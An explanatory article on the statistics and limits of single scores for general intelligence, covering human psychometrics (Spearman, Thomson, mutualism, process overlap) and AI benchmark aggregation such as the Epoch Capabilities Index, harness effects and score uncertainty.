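# The limits of a single score for general intelligence, and of benchmarks as evidence of it

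## How many test results become one score

General intelligence is the ability, if there is one, that lets a person or machine do well at many different mental tasks, not only a practised few. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have tried to measure it by giving people a set of tests and combining the results into one number, of which the IQ is the best known. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now do much the same with computer systems, fitting a single scale to results from tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. If one system scores higher than another on that scale, what we can conclude about its general ability depends heavily on how the scores were calculated. The arithmetic is fairly simple.

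### Benchmarks, language models and harnesses

Most of the AI systems in question are language models. Developers first train a language model to predict text, typically the next word in a passage, and then usually train it further to answer questions, reason through problems and take actions on a computer. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might be a few hundred science questions with an answer key, or a collection of software bugs with automatic checks that a fix works. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the system gets right.

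A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that determines what the model sees, what it remembers from one step to the next, which tools it can use and when it has to stop. (Many papers use "harness" and "scaffolding" interchangeably, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and formats that the model works from.) A published score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out, although it is usually reported under the model's name alone. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code.

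The choice of harness affects some models' scores much more than others'. Across the four harnesses in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's success rate ranged from 69.8% to 92.3%, while GLM-5.1's varied by less than one percentage point. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found mostly small effects. On the larger of its two task sets, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses running the same model were within 5 points. Still, if two models ran in different harnesses, a gap of a few points between their scores is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

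### Correlation and the positive manifold

The idea that many test results might reflect one thing goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a boys' preparatory school, he obtained the examination ranks of 33 pupils in Classics, French, English and mathematics, and adjusted them for age. He also played the boys pairs of tones to find the smallest difference in pitch each could hear. He had a ranking of musical talent for the 22 who took music lessons, and his main figures for pitch and music are based on those 22.

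Spearman then worked out how closely each pair of rankings agreed. His measure was the correlation. For each boy, let $x$ be the distance of his rank from the middle rank on one measure, and $y$ the same distance on the other. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum xy}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 \cdot \sum y^2}}$$

If boys who stand high on one measure tend to stand high on the other, most of the products $xy$ are positive and so is $r$. Two identical rankings give 1, two unrelated ones give about 0, and a complete reversal gives −1. Spearman's results were these:

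| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, with a mean of 0.61. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold. A boy's result on one test helped predict his results even on tests of unrelated subjects, not just on similar ones such as French and Classics. For example, the ability to tell two tones apart correlated more strongly with Classics (0.66) than with musical talent (0.40).

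The sample was tiny, and Spearman wrote that his conclusion needed far more support before anyone could accept it even as a general principle. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that later researchers have found the same pattern across many sets of tests and many populations. He also finds it in AI results. Among eight benchmarks with results for enough language models, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82.

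### The first principal component

When tests correlate like this, a single number can stand in for many of them with limited loss. Analysts usually build that number with principal component analysis. They first rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely scores spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. They then find the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest variance across test-takers. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would increase the variance without limit. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance measures how much of the difference between test-takers the single number captures.

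The share is easy to work out when $k$ tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value $r$. No test stands out, so each gets the same weight, $1/\sqrt{k}$. Before weighting, the sum of the tests has a variance of $k + k(k-1)r$: each test contributes its own variance of 1, and each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $r$. The weights divide this by $k$, which leaves $1 + (k-1)r$. Since the total variance of $k$ rescaled tests is $k$,

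$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

When three tests all correlate with each other at 0.6, the single score captures $(1 + 2 \times 0.6)/3 = 2.2/3$, or 73%, of the variance in their results. The other 27% comes from differences between a system's results on the three tests, which the score discards. For example, a system one standard deviation above average on all three tests gets the same score, $3/\sqrt{3}$ or about 1.73, as a system three standard deviations above average on one test and exactly average on the other two.

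The percentage of variance explained by the first component depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate. With three uncorrelated tests it is still 33%, because each component explains an equal third. If the correlation is held at 0.6, the share falls from 73% with three tests to 64% with ten, and approaches 60% as more are added, so a short set of tests looks more unified than a long one. For Spearman's six measures, the share is about 68%. Krakauer puts the typical share in human testing at 40 to 60%, whereas he found 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks. The small number of benchmarks explains only a little of that gap. Five tests that correlated at 0.5 would give 60%, and reaching 90% would take an average correlation of nearly 0.9.

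Psychologists often prefer factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis. It treats each score as a weighted sum of unobserved factors plus an error, and the factor that contributes to every score is the general factor, or *g*. Principal component analysis has no error term. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, considers this a drawback because the noise and quirks of particular benchmarks can then be mistaken for ability.

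### Placing systems that took different tests on one scale

Basic principal component analysis needs a score for every system on every test, and AI results are rarely that complete. Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks was 42% full. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once their models get nearly everything right, and older models came out before the new benchmarks existed. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different examinations, and specialists in educational testing developed item response theory to deal with it.

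The theory places test-takers and test questions on one scale. In the version that *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) adapts to AI, a system of ability 4 has an even chance of solving a task of difficulty 4. The same curve can serve for whole benchmarks:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the system's latent capability, which nobody observes directly and the analyst estimates from the scores. $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its slope. The curve is S-shaped. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens out near 100% far above that point and near 0% far below it, so a benchmark separates only systems whose capability is near its difficulty. A steeper slope narrows that range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses this curve for its Epoch Capabilities Index, compares two benchmarks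 of equal difficulty. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on the benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on the one with a slope of 0.21.

The method is useful because some systems take more than one benchmark. Suppose system A took only benchmark X, system B took only benchmark Y, and system C took both. For simplicity, let both slopes be 1 and the difficulty of X be 0.

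| System | Score on X | Score on Y | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | – | 2 |
| B | – | 73% | 3 |
| C | 73% | 27% | 1 |

On this curve, a score of 73% means that a system is 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty, 88% means 2 units above, and 27% means 1 unit below. C's result on X puts C at 1, and its result on Y puts Y's difficulty one unit higher, at 2. A's 88% on X puts A at 2, and B's 73% on Y puts B at 3. B ranks above A despite its lower percentage because C's two results show that Y is harder than X. On this scale, A should score 50% on Y and B about 95% on X, and both predictions can be checked.

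With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, keeping only models with results on at least four benchmarks so that there was enough overlap to place them all on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, since shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves every predicted score unchanged, so a capability of 3 is not three times a capability of 1. The weighting is also partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score, not the answers to single questions, and they acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much.

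The comparison of A with B depends entirely on C. If C's developers had given it a lot of practice on the kind of task in Y, raising its score there from 27% to 50%, the estimated difficulty of Y would drop from 2 to 1. B's estimated capability would then drop from 3 to 2, erasing its lead over A, though neither A nor B had changed. The method fails here because it assumes that each system has a single capability that applies equally to every test. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists this as a standard assumption of item response theory, along with the assumption that, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one question does not help predict success on another. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends that analysts check carefully that a single ability drives the answers before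 they rely on such a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. They chose it for simplicity, to see whether the results would be informative anyway.

### Construct validity and three separate questions

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that when construct validity is low, a high score on a test of "intelligence" may be irrelevant or even misleading. It reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks from leading conferences and concluded that researchers needed better ways to establish construct validity. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

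Kearns describes two classic checks. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Two mathematics benchmarks, for example, should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a geography quiz. If they don't, the scores are not evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from a general ability to do well on benchmarks. So the stronger the positive manifold (the correlation among all the tests), the harder it is to show that any benchmark measures the particular skill in its title. The same correlations support a general score, but they don't establish what it measures.

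People discussing general intelligence tend to conflate three questions: whether one number describes the test scores, whether one ability causes them, and whether they predict performance on tasks outside the tests.

An analyst can use statistics to check how well a single score describes a set of test results, either by looking at the first component's share of the variance or by hiding some of the results and seeing how well the score predicts them. A good result shows that the score is an efficient summary of these tests for these test-takers, but it may not hold for other tests or other test-takers.

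The cause of the correlations is harder to establish, because different causes can produce the same correlations. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. Several theories of human intelligence accept the regularity without assuming the capacity. Spearman attributed his correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and the 73% in the worked example doesn't show whether there is one function or several.

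*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, distinguishes construct validity from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. A single score can have external validity without a single cause behind it, provided that tasks outside the tests draw on the same mixture of abilities as the tests do. Conversely, suppose that models differed only in how much their developers had drilled them on examination-style questions. One cause would lie behind all the scores and one number would describe them almost perfectly, yet it might predict very little about work that does not look like an examination.

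## The case for a single score of general intelligence

Defenders of a single score argue mainly that one number from a broad enough set of tests predicts how people will do at school, at work and on tests they haven't taken. Many of them also believe that the number measures something real. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement that the American psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted in 1994, 52 researchers described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. They also said that intelligence tests measure it well.

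### The evidence from human testing

In human samples, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores, the lower half of Krakauer's range. The rest comes from narrower abilities and measurement error. A share of that size would not be very impressive if the factor depended on which tests a psychologist picked. *Just One g* (Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) checked this in 436 adults who had taken three sets of tests, built by different psychologists around different ideas of what intelligence includes. The general factors extracted separately from each set correlated with one another at 0.99 or more. In a later study of Dutch seamen who had taken five sets, most of the correlations were at least 0.95, but agreement was weaker for one set that consisted only of pattern puzzles.

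These correlations are between factors estimated by a statistical model that removes measurement error, so a person's actual IQ scores on two tests agree less closely. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the general factor is an accident of which tests were chosen.

The factor also predicts results outside intelligence tests. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found that general ability at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with general performance in national examinations at 16. The best-known argument about work is Gottfredson's *Why g Matters* (1997), which describes *g* as essentially "the ability to deal with cognitive complexity" and argues that it therefore helps most in complex jobs.

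How well general ability predicts job performance is in dispute. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation at 0.51. They had adjusted it up from much lower raw correlations to allow for unreliable performance ratings and because employers can rate only the people they hired. (If a firm hires mostly high scorers, its staff differ little in ability, which shrinks the correlation.) Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that the adjustment for hiring was far too large in most studies, and arrived at 0.31. A 2024 analysis by Sackett and other colleagues, limited to studies from this century, gave 0.22. Defenders of the older figure reply that the new ones correct too little. Ability accounts for 26% of the variance in job performance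 if the correlation is 0.51, but only 5% if it is 0.22, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation.

### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, made an early search for the same factor in AI. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicate models, leaving 591. They then assembled 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Nine came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

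Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, which Ilić and Gignac calculated by squaring each of the 12 tests' correlations with the factor and averaging the squares. They had also expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, as in human testing, but that model did not fit the data. After some exploration, they settled on a model with the general factor and one weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

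Better measurement may explain part of the difference from people. Language models don't get tired, and the tests had a median of 300 questions, so chance had less influence on the scores. But when Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was still 0.63.

The choice of tests is a bigger concern. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them close to one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness may have inflated the general factor's share, though they point out that even the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or learned expertise. The sample is also dated and consisted largely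 of small models, with a median size of about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ilić and Gignac had a score for every model on every test, but Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies Ho and colleagues' method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI owns the index, but Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks, funded Ho and colleagues' paper and employs two of its five authors.

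The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI relies on its own tests and the leaderboards, which include scores whatever the outcome, to limit that bias. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

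Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the calculation fits the S-shaped curve from the previous section. The calculation starts from a very wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties, and works out which combinations would make the observed scores likely. This produces a spread of plausible capabilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The calculation also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It doesn't use a model's release date, developer or training computation, so any steady rise in scores over time comes from the benchmark results.

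To make the raw capabilities easier to read, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale until two familiar models land on round numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 130 and GPT-5 on 150. For a model with raw capability $C$,

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

In Ho and colleagues' results, the raw values were 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.51 for OpenAI's o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The formula gives o3 a score of $130 + 20 \times 0.70/0.84$, or 146.7. In September 2026, with nearly a year's more data, o3's score on the index was 147.1.

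Three mathematics benchmarks from the launch of the index illustrate how it links models that never took the same test. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME of competition problems for strong secondary-school students, and FrontierMath of problems that are hard even for mathematicians. Epoch AI listed these results, among others:

| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI at launch |
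|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 54% | – | – | 112 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, and comparing their scores of 54% and 25% would rank them the wrong way round. GPT-4's two scores show that the competition problems are much harder than the word problems, and o1-mini's show that FrontierMath is harder still. The index values draw on many more benchmarks and models than these. GSM8K was already close to saturation when GPT-4 scored 92%, so it can no longer separate the best systems. It still helps to place older systems, and the scale can continue as long as some models take both old and new benchmarks.

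The links are weakest where a model scores close to zero. A score of 1% shows that a benchmark is well beyond a model, but not how far beyond. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Trends, forecasts and early warning

A summary of benchmark scores is more useful if it also predicts something outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested this on the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability, their combined score, to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the others. Capability explained 85% of the variance. When they did the same with each of the 18 single benchmarks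 that had enough data, the median variance explained was 62%. Some agreement is expected because newer models do better on nearly everything, but this also applies to the single benchmarks, most of which predicted less well than the combined score. The six that did better had at most 13 data points.

The scale spans several generations of models, so it also shows a long-run trend. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 raw units a year, or about 13 points on the published index. They extended this trend to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4, which they equated to a time horizon of 17 weeks of human work (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). They called the forecast naive. The same forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because it would have missed the effect of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.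 In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted the two kinds of model separately and found that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year and the best reasoning models gained 14.

Ho and colleagues also wanted a way to detect a sudden acceleration in progress, which might happen if AI systems took over AI research. When they simulated a doubling in the pace of improvement, their method detected it within two to three months under realistic conditions. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% with some settings. On the real data, it found a change in spring 2024, when the pace rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold. Because false alarms are so common, a positive result is little more than a reason to look for other evidence of acceleration.

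### Current scores and how firm they are

In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that within days OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly matched Fable 5.2. It also found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

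The margins at the top are often smaller than the uncertainty. These are some of the values and 90% intervals that Epoch AI published in September:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 148.0 to 152.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

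In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. The two models' intervals overlap almost completely, so the data give little reason to rank one above the other. Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. The scores of some older and smaller models are far less certain, and one model from April 2023 has an interval of 39 points. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

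A model's published score can also change when the model itself hasn't. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below the later figure. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* puts that model at 152, up from 150 in the September data. Epoch AI explains that these shifts come from refitting the whole scale as new results arrive, much as C's extra practice lowered B's estimated capability in the earlier example.

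The anchors can enlarge these movements. Suppose new results shrink the estimated raw gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5% but leave every other model's raw distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged. Epoch AI must still set this gap to 20 points, so it stretches the whole scale. A model at 140 moves up by half a point, and a model at 170 by about two. The newest models move most because they are furthest above the anchors.

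This makes forecasts harder to judge. In September, Epoch AI extended its trend line for reasoning models to 12 November and got 168, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2, released three days before that date, scored at the top of the interval. Progress may have sped up, but if the recalculations that raised the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.5 also raised recent scores in general, part of the gap between 168 and 174 comes from the change in the scale.

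### What defenders claim, and why they want a common scale

Epoch AI designed the index to capture a "broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks" and compares it to an IQ test. But it calls absolute scores "meaningless by themselves" and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indices for particular subjects. Ho and colleagues, too, treat the single number as a simplification.

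Epoch AI compares its index to the Elo rating in chess, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. The rating predicts results quite well without explaining them. One player may reach a given rating through deep calculation and another through memorised openings, but a tournament organiser can pair them fairly without knowing this. Similarly, the index can be a good summary and a useful forecasting tool even if no single ability lies behind it. Some defenders go further. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may share a common efficiency in processing information, which is a claim about causes and needs a different kind of evidence.

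The practical argument for a single score is that people who plan for AI need to compare systems across years, and single benchmarks don't last long enough. Epoch AI estimates that they tend to saturate within one to three years. A government that tracked progress on GSM8K alone would have seen almost no change after 2023. Without a common scale, officials and forecasters would still judge how fast AI is improving overall, but from whichever benchmarks came to mind. With an explicit formula, others can at least criticize the choice of tests and rerun the calculation with different ones. The calculation also takes little extra work because it reuses existing results.

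People already use the index in this way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced it as a graph that "tries to represent all of AI progress". He then listed concrete achievements, such as passing the bar exam and winning medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to explain what the rising lines meant. Readers generally need such examples, because they can't tell from a score of 174 what a model can do.

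A common scale is safer for comparing systems than for setting fixed limits. If a law had applied to any model scoring above 168, GPT-6 Astra would have been exempt at its first published score and covered when the score was recalculated as 169, though OpenAI had not changed the model. A rule that compared models within the same calculation, such as one covering every model within five points of the leader, would be less affected, because a recalculation that raises one recent model's score tends to raise its rivals' scores too.

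## The case that the general factor is a summary and not an ability

A general factor appears in any set of tests whose scores all correlate positively, whatever the cause. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance. If it had both positive and negative weights, making them all positive would increase the variance, because each test's own contribution would stay the same and the correlations between tests would add more. Every test therefore gets a positive weight, and psychologists will find a "general" dimension even if no general ability exists.

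In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi showed that a large general factor can appear without any underlying ability. He filled tables with random positive correlations between five imaginary tests. On average over 1,000 tables, a single factor described 47% of the variance. When he kept the correlations below 0.5, it described 29%. A large general factor indicates that the correlations between tests are large, but it doesn't explain them.

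### Psychometric and psychological *g*

Critics of a general ability usually accept psychometric *g* and reject only psychological *g*, the single cause supposed to lie behind it. Kovacs and Conway (2016) illustrate the difference in *Process Overlap Theory*. Someone who does better than most people on a vocabulary test will probably also do better than most at rotating shapes in their head, but it doesn't follow that they use the same ability for both. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but not *g*, because *g* describes differences between people.

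Even some defenders of *g* don't think of it as an ability. Arthur Jensen, one of the best known, denied that it was a mental process and suggested that it reflected the speed of mental operations. Speed would still be a form of psychological *g*, since differences in it would affect every ability at once.

### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce test scores with no cause common to all the tests. Each throw of 145 dice represented an imaginary pupil, whose score on each of ten tests was the total of a fixed set of those dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. Thomson and his students threw the dice for 36 pupils.

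Two of these tests correlate only because they share dice. Suppose that one test uses $n_1$ dice, another uses $n_2$, and they have $s$ in common. Each die adds the same amount of variance to a score, so the variances are proportional to $n_1$ and $n_2$, and the variation that the two scores share is proportional to $s$. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Two of Thomson's tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, which gives $5/\sqrt{420}$, or 0.24.

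Spearman's evidence for general intelligence was a pattern in the correlations between tests. If a single factor lies behind all the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their separate correlations with the factor. Every column in the table of correlations is then a multiple of every other column. Spearman checked for this pattern with a statistic that should be about 1, and it averaged 1.04 for the scores Thomson generated with dice. Thomson wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

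Thomson had arranged these overlaps by hand, and Spearman objected to that. In later work Thomson left them to chance, which gives a simpler result that Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out. Suppose the mind contains $N$ small, independent processes, which Thomson called bonds. One test draws at random on a fraction $p$ of them and another on a fraction $q$, so the tests use $pN$ and $qN$ processes. Any one process has a probability of $pq$ of taking part in both, so the tests should share about $pqN$. Putting these numbers into the formula for the dice gives

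$$r = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

If there are 1,000 processes and each test uses half of them, two tests share about 250 of their 500 and correlate at 0.5. For ten such tests, the first component accounts for $(1 + 9 \times 0.5)/10$, or 55%, of the variance, which is within the usual human range. Yet only about one process in a thousand takes part in all ten tests. The correlations also have exactly the pattern that Spearman looked for, because $\sqrt{pq}$ is the product of $\sqrt{p}$ and $\sqrt{q}$. (To produce the 90% that Krakauer found for language models on five benchmarks, each test would have to use nearly 90% of the processes.)

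Shalizi ran a version of this model with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 simulated people. A single factor described 48% of the variance in his first run and 29% on average over 1,000 runs. He compares using factor analysis to find causes to reading the time from a stopped watch, which may happen to be right but is no evidence of the time.

Random sampling has serious problems as an account of real minds. Shalizi concedes that the data it produces fit a single factor too well. In real data, similar tests such as vocabulary and reading comprehension form clusters, with higher correlations than one general factor can explain. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, although they should draw on few processes, and that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest. A LessWrong post, also titled *g,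 a statistical myth*, says that Shalizi's argument would be more convincing with a rival theory that gave a believable account of thinking, contained nothing resembling *g* and fitted the data. Two later theories are attempts to meet that standard.

### Mutualism

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory can help a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies then make the child's memory more efficient. The theory, called mutualism, uses mathematics from ecology. If lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and more kinds of plants, biologists don't need to assume a general factor of lake quality, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another.

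In the model, each ability $x_i$ has its own growth rate $a_i$ and its own limit $K_i$, which depends mainly on biology. The number $M_{ij}$ sets how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The first term is growth that slows down as the ability approaches its limit. The second is the help from all the other abilities, which can carry it past that limit. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, and rearranging the equation at that point gives

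$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

So each adult ability equals its own limit plus a small share of every other ability.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each person's limits on these abilities independently, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for another. When the abilities did not help each other, the correlations between them were close to zero. When they did, with every $M_{ij}$ set to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well.

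Such weak help is enough because every ability receives it from 15 others. In the equation, with these settings, raising a person's limit for memory by 1 unit raises adult memory by 1.14 units and each of the other 15 abilities by 0.19. Together, these small benefits produce a correlation of 0.51 between any two abilities.

People can have the same high total for different reasons. One may have an exceptionally high limit for memory, another for language, and a third may have no low limits. The model can also reproduce the clusters that random sampling misses. When van der Maas and colleagues set the strength of help between abilities to 0.08 within each of four groups and 0.02 between groups, they got four narrower factors under a general one. Adult abilities in the model don't depend on a child's starting levels or growth rates, which would explain why tests in the first three years of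 life barely predict scores at 18.

### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway return to Thomson's idea that tests share processes, but they don't think the sharing is random. In their theory, many kinds of tests draw on the same executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing an obvious answer. One of their examples is the series 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the choices for the next number. Most people think of 16 first, but it isn't one of the choices, so they have to drop it and look for another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. A puzzle made of shapes may require the same self-control, which would explain why people's scores on number series and shape puzzles correlate strongly.

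To answer a question correctly, a person has to cope with both its executive demands and its verbal or spatial demands, so the theory multiplies the probabilities of doing each, whereas Thomson's dice are added together. Someone who copes with the executive demands half the time can't score above 50%, however good their vocabulary is. Kovacs and Conway use this bottleneck to explain why *g* accounts for more of the variance among people with lower scores. If weak executive processes hold someone back on every test, strengths in particular subjects make less difference.

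Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which people watch two streams of letters and digits and must switch between them when a sign appears. Some people keep failing to switch even though they can repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. These failures are almost universal among people whose IQ on tests of unfamiliar reasoning problems is below 85, and very rare above 100. In a reply published with the article, Roberto Colom and colleagues point out that the failures therefore can't explain the large differences among people who score above 100.

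The theory explains narrow tests and brain damage better than Thomson's does. Repeating a list of digits backwards demands more of executive processes than repeating it forwards, and it also correlates more strongly with *g*. One study of patients estimated that damage to certain frontal and parietal areas lowered reasoning IQ by 6.5 points, while the same amount of damage elsewhere lowered it by 1 point.

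Kovacs and Conway (2019) interpret IQ as an index of several specific abilities, and describe *g* as an "illusion of explanation". If they are right, *g* resembles socioeconomic status, which sums up facts such as a person's income and education but does not cause them.

### What defenders of *g* reply

General factors from different sets of tests correlate almost perfectly. Defenders of a single ability cite this as evidence, but Thomson's model predicts it too. If all the tests draw at random on the same pool of processes, a test shares as many processes, on average, with tests in another set as with tests in its own. Tests then correlate as highly across sets as within them, so the factors estimated for each set correlate at 1. Mutualism predicts the same result when all the abilities help each other equally. In process overlap theory, the specific abilities largely cancel out across a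 broad set of tests, so the general factor mostly reflects executive processes. The agreement therefore shows that *g* is not an accident of test choice, but it doesn't favour a single ability over these alternatives.

The rival models can also account for the predictive value of *g*, although Tredoux complains that Thomson never addressed it. A score that adds up many useful processes will predict success in any examination or job that uses them. Shalizi guesses that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would predict success in life even better than IQ does, though nobody would think it measured a single trait.

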